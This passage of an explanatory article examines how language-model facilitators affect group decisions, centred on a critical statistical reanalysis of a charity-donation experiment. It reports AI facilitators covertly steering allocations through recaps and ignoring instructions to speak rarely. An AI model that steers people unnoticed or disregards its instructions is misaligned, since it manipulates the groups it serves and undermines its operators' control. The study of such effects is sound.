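# How language model facilitators affect group decisions and consensus

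## What does a language model facilitator do in a group discussion?

A facilitator is a person or computer program that manages a group's discussion but has no vote in it. Facilitators recap what members have said, ask questions, invite quiet people to speak and keep the discussion on topic. People have long done this work in public consultations, company workshops and focus groups, and researchers are now also trying it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. In a typed discussion, software sends the model the conversation so far, along with written instructions on how to facilitate (the prompt). The model returns a message, which appears in the chat among everyone else's, or returns nothing if the instructions allow silence.

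Language model facilitators are appealing in large part because they could run both public deliberations and short meetings for only the cost of computing. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for AI support in democratic deliberation partly because traditional deliberation does not scale. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people study a policy question together and make recommendations, typically has 50 to 200 members, and a deliberative poll needs trained facilitators, a venue and payment for participants. Hardly anyone hires a professional facilitator for something as small as a five-minute team meeting.

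But even an accurate recap involves a choice about what to put in it. Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have $900 to spend on their street. Before they talk, each writes down how they would divide it:

| | Playground | Lighting | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Cleo | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A facilitator could tell the three neighbours that two of them want at least half of the money to go to the playground. Or it could tell them that all three would give lighting 30%, so they only need to decide how to divide the rest between the playground and the garden. Both summaries are true, and neither recommends anything. After hearing the first, the group might give the playground half and then ask what it can spare for Cleo, ending at 55% for the playground, 30% for lighting and 15% for the garden. After hearing the second, it might split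 the remaining money equally, with 35% each for the playground and the garden. The garden gets $135 in the first case and $315 in the second, though all three neighbours fully agree on the outcome in both.

Real neighbours may not react this way. Experiments can test whether they do, and the answer may depend on what the model does in the discussion.

### Four roles for a model

A live facilitator takes part while people are still talking. For example, in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used large language models (LLMs) as facilitators in live group chats on Deliberate Lab, a platform for experiments with several participants at once. According to Wang and Dow (2026) in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, such systems can already track who has spoken and nudge the others, flag agenda items that the group has neglected,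 cluster ideas as they come up, and propose follow-up questions.

The model's authority varies widely. It may pass private suggestions to a human moderator, post visibly as a co-host, or run the whole session. Wang and Dow expect it to have some influence in every arrangement. Private suggestions can draw a moderator towards some threads and away from others, a co-host's written summaries can become the "official" account of what matters, and when the model runs the session, its mistakes have wider effects because it controls the agenda. These are well-motivated predictions based on a synthesis of earlier research, and Wang and Dow did not run an experiment of their own.

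A model can also turn what members have said into a summary or group statement for them to read, amend or endorse, without joining the conversation. The Habermas Machine, another Google DeepMind system, works this way. Pol.is, an online platform for civic deliberation, already sorts participants' opinions into clusters in real time. Enríquez and colleagues see language models as a way to turn thousands of contributions into a readable overview, but warn that such overviews often underrepresent minority views.

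The model can also rewrite a person's message before the others see it, perhaps to make it clearer or less hostile, or to translate it. All the views still come from the members, but they read them in wording that the model has altered.

Finally, a model can join the discussion as a participant with its own opinions, such as a devil's advocate instructed to argue against whatever the group is about to decide. Members can at least see that it is taking a side and discount what it writes accordingly.

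Real systems combine these roles. For example, a live facilitator that posts a recap every two minutes also writes summaries. But a finding about one role may not apply to another, because rewriting a message and recapping the whole discussion let a model affect the result in quite different ways.

### What counts as steering

Steering is the difference a facilitator causes in what groups decide, compared with what similar groups decide without one. For example, if groups without a facilitator give the garden 30% of the budget on average and groups with one give it 25%, the facilitator has steered the garden's share down by five percentage points. Researchers can't measure steering from a single group, because they can't observe what that group would have decided without the facilitator. They therefore need many groups, and they need to assign the facilitator at random so that the two sets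 of groups otherwise differ only by chance.

A facilitator can steer a group's decision by offering a good reason that convinces people. It can also do so by calling on the garden's opponents first or leaving an objection out of a recap, even if nobody hears a new reason. Most people would be content for a group to change its decision after learning a relevant fact, but much less content if it did so because an objection was left out. Both kinds of steering can shift the average allocation, so persuasion has to be measured separately. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) develops a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small discussion groups.

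Steering can also be unintentional. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, give examples of both deliberate and unintentional steering. One of them attended the weekly meetings of the Participatory Budgeting Council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide on public spending. He saw moderators interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda to suit themselves and warn that people who criticised the city government would get no city money for their projects. Organisers also often recruit moderators from local groups that work on a particular issue, such as education, and these moderators may tilt a discussion towards their cause without meaning to. Because the definition covers both kinds, researchers can measure a language model's steering by what happened to the money, without first settling what, if anything, the model intends.

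A facilitator can change what a group decides without changing how much its members agree. The three neighbours agreed completely after either summary, but the garden's share differed by $180 depending on which one they heard. A test that measures only agreement can therefore miss steering entirely. When groups divided money among charities, Parisi and colleagues found that facilitation did not significantly change how much members agreed, yet it moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. A facilitator can also raise agreement from poor to perfect without changing the average division of the money. Suppose the neighbours would have kept their opening positions without help, and a facilitator brings all three to the average of those positions, which is 40% for the playground and 30% each for lighting and the garden.

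### Moderators and discussion leaders before AI

People who lead discussions can also steer them. Spada and Vreeland tested this in 2007 in an introductory politics course at Yale University, where 107 students voted on their own coursework. The students chose between writing three short papers or one short and one long paper, and between taking a single cumulative final exam or a midterm and a non-cumulative final. The votes were binding on the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

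The students discussed each question for 15 minutes in 24 small groups and then voted by secret ballot. A graduate student moderated each group, and for each question the researchers randomly gave the moderator either a neutral script or one that favoured an option. Moderators whose script favoured an option read out three short statements, at the start, middle and end, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. In one script for the long paper, the moderator pointed out that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of an assignment, and that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one.

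In the groups with a neutral moderator, 83% voted for the three short papers and 17% for the option with a long paper. Where the moderator argued for the long paper, its support was 20.5 percentage points higher. This result was significant at the 5% level or better in every statistical model that Spada and Vreeland fitted. Where the moderator favoured the short papers, support for them was 14 points higher, but the evidence for that effect was weak and disappeared once the analysis accounted for students' prior opinions. Support for the short papers was already at 83%, so it could not rise much further. In the exam vote, nearly 94% of students in the neutral groups wanted the midterm, and a moderator who argued against it reduced that support by about 20 points.

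These effects are large for three scripted statements, especially since the moderators complained afterwards that the script had left them feeling paralysed. But each script combined an endorsement with an argument, and the design cannot separate their effects, so the argument itself may have persuaded some students. Undergraduates may also defer to graduate students. The main regressions treat the 107 votes as independent, although the researchers assigned the scripts by group and group members heard one another speak. With only 24 groups, the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published significance levels imply.

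Spada and Vreeland also tested a turn-taking rule, which is more relevant to a facilitator that offers no opinions. They randomly told some groups that every student must have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the discussion of the papers, this rule raised support for the unpopular option by about 17 percentage points, whatever the moderator's script. It had no significant effect in the exam discussion, possibly because so few students there held the minority view, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. If the effect is real, a rule that most people would call fair, and that favours no option, changed votes by nearly as much as open advocacy did.

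The other experiment was part of a national forum that São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the coast of Central Africa, held in 2004 after the discovery of oil. Citizens across the country met in small groups to discuss how to spend public money, and discussion leaders were assigned to the meetings at random. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) uses this random assignment to test whether leaders affected the outcomes of the discussions. After allowing for differences between locations, the researchers could reject the hypothesis of no leader effect at the 95% level for seven of twelve outcomes, compared with about one expected by chance. For many outcomes, the identity of the leader accounted for more than a third of the variation between groups.

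A third of the variation is hard to picture, and Humphreys and colleagues offer a small model that helps. Take a choice between two options. Left alone, a group picks option 1 with probability q, and a share α of the leaders prefer option 1. A leader who dislikes what the group is about to choose manages to reverse it with probability β. Working the model through, the share of variation that leaders explain is

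R² = β²α(1 − α) / [p(1 − p)], where p = (1 − β)q + βα.

Here p is the overall chance that a group ends up with option 1. R² cannot exceed β, so the share of variation explained is a lower bound on how often leaders get their way when they disagree with the group. If groups and leaders are both evenly split, R² equals β², and a third of the variation corresponds to leaders who overturn an unwelcome decision about 58% of the time. That figure is probably too high. Imai and Yamamoto (2008), in *Causal Inference with Measurement Error*, count 148 discussion groups, and some thirty to forty leaders ran them. With so few groups per leader, a fair amount of variation will match differences between leaders by chance unless the calculation corrects for it. The significance tests are firmer evidence than this estimate.

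It is less clear how the leaders influenced the decisions. Group decisions tended to match the leaders' own preferences, but the organisers recorded those preferences only after the meetings, so a leader may have adopted the group's view rather than the reverse. Imai and Yamamoto use the study to illustrate this kind of measurement error. Even so, the random assignment shows that it mattered who led.

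Persuasion may not have been the leaders' main route of influence, though the evidence for this is weak. Surveys of individuals found no significant overall shift in private opinion on any question except tax, where the average preferred rate fell from 16% to 11%, but the effects of leaders who pulled in opposite directions could have cancelled out in those averages. The leaders also reported the outcomes of the meetings they moderated, and some of their influence may have come from what they reported as the group's view. A language model does the same job when it writes up a group's position.

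Not every study finds an effect like this. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues ran a nationwide deliberation in Tanzania on how to use the revenue from newly discovered natural gas, and saw no evidence that facilitators had influenced the results. Spada and Vreeland review an earlier experiment that found no robust difference between groups with active moderators and groups with passive ones. None of those moderators gave an opinion. Human facilitators can steer groups, sometimes by a lot, but how much seems to depend on what they say and what powers they have.

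Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random, partly because the biases of different people may then offset one another. If every group instead has the same model with the same prompt, any bias in the model will tend to push them all the same way. The method used in São Tomé could not detect such a shared bias, because it measures leaders' influence by how much their groups differ from one another. Humphreys and colleagues concede that their design, with a leader in every meeting, could not measure the total effect of leadership. An experiment needs some groups without a facilitator to detect a bias that all the facilitated groups share.

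## How can an experiment give a group discussion real stakes?

An experiment on steering also needs participants who care about the decision. The Yale students cared because they had to write whatever papers the class voted for. People who sign up online for an hour of paid research may agree to anything just to end the conversation. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of participant pay in studies of people making decisions with AI, found that 41 of 88 papers mention only a base payment, which participants earn whether or not they decide carefully.

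Parisi and colleagues gave their discussions real stakes by telling each group that its choices would help to divide a donation among charities. Afterwards, they paid out the full $7,200.

### Three rounds and nine charities

Parisi and colleagues ran two studies in November 2025 and presented them in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and paid them $15 an hour. Each participant joined two strangers and went by an animal name, such as Lion or Goose.

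The nine charities cover a range of causes, so that people would disagree about them. Two work for animals (the International Fund for Animal Welfare and WildAid) and two for the environment (Clean Ocean Action and Rainforest Action Network). The other five support women (the Global Fund for Women), humanitarian aid in Sudan, eye care in India, homes for orphans, and children in remote villages. The rating service Charity Navigator scored all nine above 90%, so participants had little reason to reject any as badly run.

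Each round used three of the nine charities, drawn at random. Each member privately divided a budget among the three with sliders. The group then discussed the split in a text chat for up to five minutes, with or without a facilitator, and each member privately divided the budget again. One participant, Otter, moved from 65%, 25% and 10% to 40%, 60% and 0%. After a short survey, the group moved on to three new charities, covering all nine in three rounds. Sessions averaged a little over 50 minutes.

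Chat messages were not binding, so a member could type "sounds good" and then submit a different split. The final allocations are therefore better evidence of agreement than the conversation.

Every group went through three conditions, one per round, in random order. The researchers can therefore compare each group with itself, which helps since three stubborn people are likely to be stubborn in all three rounds. The random order keeps practice from favouring one condition, which matters because groups tended to agree more in later rounds. But it doesn't prevent a facilitator's influence from carrying over. A group that has just watched a model ask everyone for exact percentages may do this on its own in the next round, which would make the unfacilitated rounds look more like the facilitated ones than they should.

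In the study that included discussions without a facilitator, the random draw assigned each charity to about 75 discussions per condition, so the researchers could compare each charity's average share with and without a facilitator.

### What the payout rewards

A group's allocation in a round is the average of its three members' final allocations. The group also gets a consensus score from 0 to 100, which is higher the closer those final allocations are. Parisi and colleagues told participants that they would rank groups by this score and give the higher ones more influence over the donation. They then weighted each group's allocation by its score, so the share of the money going to a charity c is

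share of c = Σ (w × x) / Σ w,

where w is a group's consensus score, x is the percentage it gave to c, and the sums run over all the groups.

Suppose only two groups took part, and they divided $900 among a women's fund, an ocean charity and a home for orphans. Everyone in Group A chose the same split, but the members of Group B disagreed and scored 50.

| | Women's fund | Ocean charity | Home for orphans | Consensus score |
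|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100 |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50 |
| Donation | $360 | $270 | $270 | |

With equal weights, the women's fund and the home for orphans would each have received $315. Group A's extra weight moved $45 from one to the other.

If Group B's members had all compromised on 25% for the women's fund, 30% for the ocean charity and 45% for the orphans, their score would have risen to 100. The home for orphans would then have received more money, $292.50, despite its smaller share.

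Parisi and colleagues describe the task as "incentive-compatible". It gives people who care about the charities a reason to take the discussion seriously, but not a reason to report exactly what they want. A member who privately prefers 60% for the orphans may do more for them by submitting the 45% that everyone else accepted, because agreement increases the group's weight. The final allocations therefore mix what people believe with what they will concede to gain influence. A comprehension check before the first round made sure participants understood that agreement brought influence.

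The payout doesn't depend on why people agree. Three people who accept the first split anyone types get the same weight as three who reach it after five minutes of argument. The payout also doesn't depend on how much the group agreed at the start, although the study's main outcome is the change in the score between the two allocations. A group that agreed before anyone spoke would get full weight and show no improvement.

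The sums were small, too. The 293 groups held 879 discussions, so each discussion decided about $8 on average. In Study 2, where groups typically scored about 80 after talking, a group that raised its score from 50 to 100 would have gained control of roughly $6 more. Participants kept none of this money and earned about $13 for the session however they divided the donation. The amounts may have felt larger, since each slider setting corresponded to a dollar amount out of a fixed total. A few dollars for a good cause are much better stakes than an imaginary budget, but far smaller than those a town faces when deciding which school to close.

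### Models and prompts

Study 1 compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each group used all three models, and 204 people in 68 groups completed the study. The models had the same minimal prompt, which told them to help the group explore how to split the donation and move towards consensus on exact percentages. Parisi and colleagues wanted the prompt to resemble one a busy manager might write.

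This prompt didn't forbid the model from proposing numbers, and in one published transcript GPT-5 mini opened the discussion by offering three splits to choose from. Study 1 also had no unfacilitated condition. It allows comparisons between models, but comparing them with no facilitator requires using groups from Study 2, which had a separate sample.

Study 2 used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied the instructions. Each of its 225 groups (675 participants in total) had one round with a summarization facilitator, one with a principles facilitator and one with no facilitator.

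The summarization facilitator was prompted to recap views when the group needed clarity, point out shared themes and tensions, and suggest a next step, such as first agreeing on the main priority. It was not allowed to propose an allocation, judge ideas, take sides or add its own arguments, but it could invite the group to look for a midpoint. Each message had to be one to three sentences long. Under the prompt's definition, a group reached consensus if it settled on one split, came very close to one, or openly recognised that it would not agree, although the payout gave no credit for recognising a disagreement.

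The principles facilitator was prompted not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas, and to speak only when it detected one of six failures in the discussion. Each time it checked the chat, it recorded which failure it detected, if any.

| Failure | What the prompt told the model to do | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort or engagement | Encourage brief reasons, without pressure | 84 |
| Drifting off topic | Allow small tangents, then return to the decision | 52 |
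| Uneven participation | Wait a bit, then make room for the quiet member | 277 |
| Agreement that comes too early or without reasons | Draw out a reason, check that the agreement is real, or invite an alternative | 636 |
| Stuck between two splits | Point out the options in between | 253 |
| Members give reasons but ignore one another's | Invite them to respond to each other | 380 |

The model recorded no failure another 1,295 times. These are the model's own diagnoses, so they may not match what went wrong in the discussions. It often sent no message after recording a failure, and it sent about four messages per discussion.

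The most common diagnosis, early or unexplained agreement, is in tension with the rest of the experiment. The payout gives a group more influence for agreeing, and the prompt instructs the model to help the group reach consensus, but also to question consensus that comes too easily. A facilitator that questioned easy consensus well could improve a group's reasoning and lower its score, so it would be unfair to judge the principles facilitator on the score alone.

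All the facilitators had instructions to speak rarely and stay silent if unsure, but some followed them much more closely than others. In Study 1, Gemini wrote about 540 words per discussion, more than four times as many as the three participants combined. GPT-5 mini wrote about 580 and Haiku about 230. With the more detailed prompts of Study 2, Gemini wrote 186 words as the summarization facilitator and 120 as the principles facilitator. A difference between conditions could therefore come from how much the model wrote as well as what it wrote.

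### Who took part, and who dropped out

One person leaving a live group experiment can spoil the whole group's data, as Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) note in *Deliberate Lab*, which describes the platform used for the charity study. Parisi and colleagues recruited 258 people for Study 1 and 796 for Study 2, and excluded every group that lost a member during a round. The final samples were 21% and 15% smaller than the numbers recruited. Each group went through all three conditions, so excluding a group removes data from every condition and shouldn't favour any of them. But the people who remained were willing to chat with strangers for nearly an hour, so the results may not apply to less patient groups.

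The participants were 35 years old on average, and more than half had studied at university. About 3% took part twice despite a filter meant to prevent this. Parisi and colleagues kept the data from these people because each repeat was in a different group. Keeping it seems harmless because so few people repeated.

In one Study 1 transcript, a participant called Gorilla may have used a chatbot. Less than a minute after the facilitator's welcome, Gorilla posted a polished paragraph of nearly 100 words justifying a split of 40%, 30% and 30%, followed by "Guy how about this". The group adopted the split. One suspicious message is weak evidence, but if participants often consulted their own chatbots, then AI also influenced some of the groups without a facilitator, and the study would understate how much AI affects a discussion.

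### Should there have been a human facilitator?

Neither study included a human facilitator. Parisi and colleagues argue that meetings this short would realistically have no facilitator if they didn't use a language model. They add that human facilitators differ from one another, which would make the comparisons noisier, and that hiring enough of them would have meant a smaller sample. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*.

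This answer helps a company decide whether to switch the facilitator on, but it is less useful for explaining why the facilitator changed a decision. If a person had recapped the same discussions, the money might have moved in the same direction, which would suggest that the effect comes from recaps in general. Even a fixed message reminding people to propose percentages might have produced part of the effect.

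A larger design can separate these explanations. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people in 281 live groups to a human facilitator, a GPT-4o facilitator, a single message prompting them to share information, or no facilitation. Comparing a language model with a human facilitator is therefore expensive but feasible with a similar number of groups. Parisi and colleagues made no such comparison, and accept that they can't say whether a language model does better or worse than a person.

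### Were five minutes and small models enough?

Five minutes is little time to deliberate, and groups without a facilitator exchanged 15 messages on average. In one of these groups, a participant called Zebra asked another member to justify giving so much to the women's charity, and the chat closed six seconds later. Parisi and colleagues chose the limit partly to fit three rounds into a session and partly to study short meetings, such as a team's daily check-in or a quick committee vote. They concede that it limits the depth of discussion, and that the effects might fade or grow if people had longer. Either seems possible, because members could use the extra time to correct a misleading recap, but the facilitator would also have more chances to produce one.

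Parisi and colleagues' choice of models is easier to criticise in hindsight. They call the models "frontier", but each was its developer's smaller, faster option, and they turned off extended reasoning where they could. They wanted quick replies because if a facilitator thinks for half a minute during a five-minute chat, the conversation will have moved on. They tested only three models because more would have made the session too long.

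Newer models have since replaced these. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a later project that shares two researchers with the charity study, used Gemini 3 Flash as the facilitator. Newer models may be better at staying neutral, or simply more persuasive, and we can't tell which from the charity study. Its estimates of steering apply most directly to one model from 2025 under two prompts, since only Study 2 compared facilitated and unfacilitated rounds within the same groups. The facilitators were also deliberately simple, and Parisi and colleagues expect that facilitators trained on group outcomes might behave differently.

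### Other ways to make a decision count

Liu and colleagues used three kinds of incentive in one project. In the first task, a charity receives a donation if all three members agree on it. This is harsher than the charity study's payout, because members can't settle a disagreement by splitting the money. In the second, participants negotiate over real money for themselves, under rules that give them unequal bargaining power and prevent an even split. The third is an open policy discussion with a bonus for "high-quality engagement". The researchers measure this by the number of messages, which probably rewards chattiness at least as much as quality.

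Córdova and colleagues had groups choose among three job candidates, one of whom was objectively the best, and paid a bonus only if all three members picked that person. In the charity study, by contrast, any unanimous split earned full weight. A correct answer also lets researchers judge whether a facilitator made the decision better or worse. When a facilitator shifts money from one reputable charity to another, researchers can say only that it changed the decision.

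In the hiring task, facilitation by a language model helped groups pick the best candidate more often. Each member held facts that the others lacked, which gave the facilitator something useful to draw out. In the charity study, everyone had the same information and little to gain personally. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitation may have a larger effect where knowledge is uneven or interests conflict. Their results on agreement are therefore a poor guide to hiring panels or wage negotiations.

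The results on steering may not transfer to those settings either. People might defend their own money harder than a charity's share of someone else's money, and would then be harder for a facilitator to steer.

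## Did the facilitators change where the money went?

In Study 2, groups with a facilitator gave less of their budget to the Global Fund for Women than groups without one did. The share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarization facilitator. Parisi and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic steering" and report p < 0.001 for the differences, which means that if the facilitators had no effect, gaps this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

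They give exact figures only for the women's charity, and the largest shift they report is 5.5 points. A bar chart shows that some of the other eight charities gained and others lost. Every group had to divide exactly 100% of a budget, so if the women's charity loses 5.5 points, the two charities beside it in that round gain 5.5 points between them. Those two charities varied from group to group, so its losses would have added only about 0.7 points to each of the other eight on average.

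Parisi and colleagues also found larger shifts for charities whose allocations varied more in unfacilitated groups. They suspect the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. But chance alone would produce the same pattern. If some groups give a charity 10% and others give it 60%, its average will differ a lot between two random samples of groups, even if the facilitator does nothing. A fair comparison would divide each charity's shift by its standard error, which is the typical size of a shift due to chance.

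### What the shifts were worth

The groups in Study 2 controlled $6,281, or about $9.30 for each of their 675 discussions. In each condition, the women's charity came up in about 75 discussions, which together allocated roughly $700. If we ignore the consensus weights, the principles facilitator cost the charity 5.5% of that, or $38, and the summarization facilitator cost it 3.8%, or $27, for a total of about $65. This rough calculation is not from the paper, but the weights should barely change it because the average final consensus score was between 95 and 96 in all three conditions.

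The women's charity received $712 from Study 2. By this estimate, it would have received about $777 without any facilitators, so it lost about 8%.

| Charity | Study 1 payout | Study 2 payout | Total | Share of its rounds, Study 1 | Share of its rounds, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in remote villages | $108 | $928 | $1,036 | 35% | 44% |
| Homes for orphans | $90 | $883 | $973 | 29% | 42% |
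| Humanitarian aid in Sudan | $144 | $802 | $946 | 47% | 38% |
| Global Fund for Women | $126 | $712 | $838 | 41% | 34% |
| Eye care in India | $90 | $631 | $721 | 29% | 30% |
| International Fund for Animal Welfare | $99 | $586 | $685 | 32% | 28% |
| Clean Ocean Action | $99 | $586 | $685 | 32% | 28% |
| Rainforest Action Network | $81 | $586 | $667 | 26% | 28% |
| WildAid | $81 | $568 | $649 | 26% | 27% |

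The payouts come from Parisi and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Each group discussed every charity in one of its three rounds, so a charity's share of the money in the rounds where it was discussed is about three times its share of the whole pot. An even split would give each charity 33% of a round's money.

Across Study 2, the women's charity received about 34% of the money in its rounds. Together with the reported shifts, this implies that it received about 37% without a facilitator, 33% with the summarization facilitator and 32% with the principles facilitator. A typical group gave it a bit more than an equal share without a facilitator and a bit less with one.

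The 5.5-point shift must have had some effect on the real donation, because the groups' allocations determined it. Parisi and colleagues cite their payout figures as evidence of this effect, but those figures combine all three conditions, so they don't show how much money the charity lost. The charity still received the fourth-largest donation of the nine, slightly more than an equal share of the $7,200.

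A $65 shift is small, but a city that used such a facilitator to divide $10 million among three programmes would move $550,000 if the 5.5-point shift carried over. Residents in any one discussion could not detect the shift, because it can be seen only by comparing many groups.

### The animal charity in Study 1

The other charity Parisi and colleagues single out is the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW). They report that it received a larger share with Gemini in Study 1, where the model had only the minimal prompt, than in groups without a facilitator. Study 1 had no unfacilitated groups, so those groups must come from Study 2.

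This makes the IFAW result much weaker than the result for the women's charity. Participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, and the two samples differed. Half of the participants in Study 1 were men, compared with 43% in Study 2, and 20% in Study 1 listed high school as their level of education, compared with 8% in Study 2. People with different backgrounds may simply like different charities.

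The payouts suggest that the two studies differed a lot. The homes for orphans received about 29% of the money in their rounds in Study 1 and 42% in Study 2. That 13-point gap is more than twice the largest steering effect that Parisi and colleagues report, and there is no way to tell how much of it the facilitators caused. IFAW's share was about four points higher in Study 1, but so was Clean Ocean Action's. The payouts combine all three models, so they don't show Gemini's effect separately. The Study 1 amounts are all multiples of $9, which suggests that someone rounded the shares before dividing the money, but rounding can't account for a 13-point gap.

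In the same kind of comparison, the women's charity received about 41% of the money in its Study 1 rounds, more than the estimated 37% in the unfacilitated rounds of Study 2. This could mean that facilitators with a minimal prompt helped the charity, although the more carefully prompted ones hurt it. But the two studies had different participants, which is at least as good an explanation and could equally explain the rise for IFAW.

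The IFAW result also comes from few discussions. Gemini facilitated 68 discussions in Study 1, and IFAW was an option in about 23 of them. In one of these, all three members preferred animals to orphans from the start, and they gave IFAW 50%. With 23 discussions, one group that gives 50% instead of 28% raises the average by about one percentage point.

### Could the women's charity result be chance?

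The comparison for the women's charity is better because it stays within Study 2 and Parisi and colleagues assigned the conditions at random. But they describe their analyses of steering as exploratory, whereas they specified their questions about consensus and preferences in advance. They chose the sample size to detect changes in consensus and did no separate calculation for the charities. Alsobay and colleagues, by contrast, preregistered their facilitation experiment, committing to a plan before they collected the data. In the abstract of the charity study, Parisi and colleagues present the shifts as one of two risks they identified, without calling the analysis exploratory.

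With two facilitators and nine charities, there are 18 comparisons, so a shift could appear somewhere by chance. If the facilitators had no effect on any charity and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0028. A p-value below 0.001 passes easily. It would also pass, just barely, if the count included another 27 comparisons for the three models and nine charities in Study 1. So the number of comparisons isn't a serious problem for the result, as long as the p-value is right.

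But the p-value may be wrong, because it depends on whether the test counted people or groups. Parisi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error to get t. For p to fall to 0.001, t has to reach about 3.3. The standard error gets smaller as the number of independent observations grows. Each condition had about 75 discussions of the women's charity, which produced about 225 individual allocations, and Parisi and colleagues don't appear to say which number they used. They state that the group is the independent unit for the consensus score, but that score exists only for a whole group, whereas each person submits an allocation.

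Three people who have just agreed on a split aren't three independent observations. In the median unfacilitated group in Study 2, the final consensus score was 100, which requires all three members to submit the same percentages. The second and third answers from such a group add almost no information about what other groups would do. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which a test that counts people understates the variance of an average:

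design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For groups of three with a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.6, or about 1.6, and a t of 3.3 falls to about 2.0. The p-value then rises from 0.001 to about 0.04. That would still count as significant if the women's charity were the only one anyone had tested, but it falls well short of the threshold for 18 comparisons. If every group agreed perfectly, t would fall to 1.9 and the result wouldn't be significant even on its own.

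The published numbers provide some evidence about whether the test counted groups or people. For a 3.8-point shift to reach p < 0.001 with 75 groups in each condition, the standard deviation of the groups' allocations to the women's charity could be at most about 7 points. Roughly two thirds of groups would have to be within 7 points of the average. If the test counted 225 people in each condition, the standard deviation could be as high as 12 points. The wording is ambiguous, and the p-value may apply only to the larger shift, in which case the limit for groups rises to 10 points.

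Even a spread of 10 points seems narrow for people dividing a budget three ways with sliders. In one published transcript without a facilitator, the group settled on 20% for women. In another, with the principles facilitator, the members started at 60%, 45% and 40%, and two of them were still calling women the top priority when time ran out. Parisi and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they are weak evidence about the usual spread. Still, the test more likely counted people, which would make the true p-value higher than the published one.

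### Were the groups different before they talked?

Each group discussed the women's charity only once, so different groups discussed it with and without a facilitator.

Parisi and colleagues report a difference in final allocations and don't appear to have adjusted it for the opening ones. The groups without a facilitator might have favored the women's charity more to begin with. Suppose their members gave it 37% both before and after the discussion, while members of the groups with the principles facilitator gave it 33% before and 31.5% after. The final allocations would differ by 5.5 points, but 4 of those points would have been there before the discussion. Random assignment makes a large initial gap unlikely, and an ordinary statistical test allows for one if it uses the right unit of analysis. But every participant recorded an allocation before the discussion, so the comparison could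 have been adjusted for any initial gap directly.

The alternatives to the women's charity also varied between discussions. People may give it less when the alternatives are orphans and famine relief than when they are rainforests and WildAid. The eight other charities make 28 possible pairs, so with about 75 discussions per condition, each pair came up fewer than three times on average in each condition. One condition could easily have had more appealing alternatives than another.

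The charity's share was lower with both facilitators, but this is much weaker evidence than two independent comparisons would provide, because Parisi and colleagues compared both with the same 75 or so unfacilitated discussions. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to women, both facilitators would appear to have lowered the charity's share. The results also don't show that the principles facilitator steered groups more than the summarization facilitator did, since the 1.7-point gap between them is small enough to be chance.

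Even if the effect is real, 5.5 points is probably an overestimate. It is the largest of many shifts, and chance usually inflates the largest. With 75 groups in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of almost half a standard deviation or more, which is about 7 points if the groups' allocations had a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment of this size will mostly miss smaller effects and tend to exaggerate the ones it detects.

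### What would settle it

Parisi and colleagues could have two good replies. Their test may have used group averages. If so, the objection that it counted people instead of groups would not apply. Also, "p < 0.001" gives only an upper limit on p. If t was 5 when they counted people, the correction would lower it to about 3.1, just above the threshold for 18 comparisons.

Adjusting for the opening allocations could also strengthen the result. Much of the variation in what groups finally give comes from what their members wanted at the start, and the adjustment would remove that variation from the standard error. For example, if group averages before and after the discussion correlate at 0.7, the standard error shrinks by almost 30%. If the estimated shift stays the same, a t-statistic of about 2.0 then rises to nearly 2.9.

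The published result is a good reason to look for steering, but weak evidence that these facilitators disadvantage this charity. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Someone with the data could do a much better analysis in an afternoon. They would average the three members' allocations in each group, then estimate each facilitator's effect on the final average, adjusting for the opening average and the two rival charities.

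They could then check the result with a randomization test, which keeps every allocation as it is but randomly shuffles which group had which facilitator in which round. After each shuffle, they would recalculate all 18 shifts, divide each by its standard error and record the largest result. Several thousand shuffles would show how often chance produces a shift as large, relative to its standard error, as the real one. Because the test moves whole groups, it doesn't treat three people who agree as three independent observations. It also accounts for the number of comparisons and for the shared baseline.

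Outsiders can't yet run this analysis. Parisi and colleagues have published their prompts, survey questions and several transcripts, but the current version of the paper has no data-availability statement, and Google DeepMind's page for it doesn't link to the data. A short table listing each group's charities, condition, and allocations before and after the discussion would be enough to run it.

A replication would be better still, because researchers could name the women's charity in advance as the one to test. Tsai, Qian and colleagues have released the code for Deliberate Lab, so others can run the same kind of discussion. If the groups' allocations have a standard deviation of 15 points, a replication would need about 117 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. Detecting a 3-point shift would take nearly 400 per condition.

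## How can a summary change what a group chooses?

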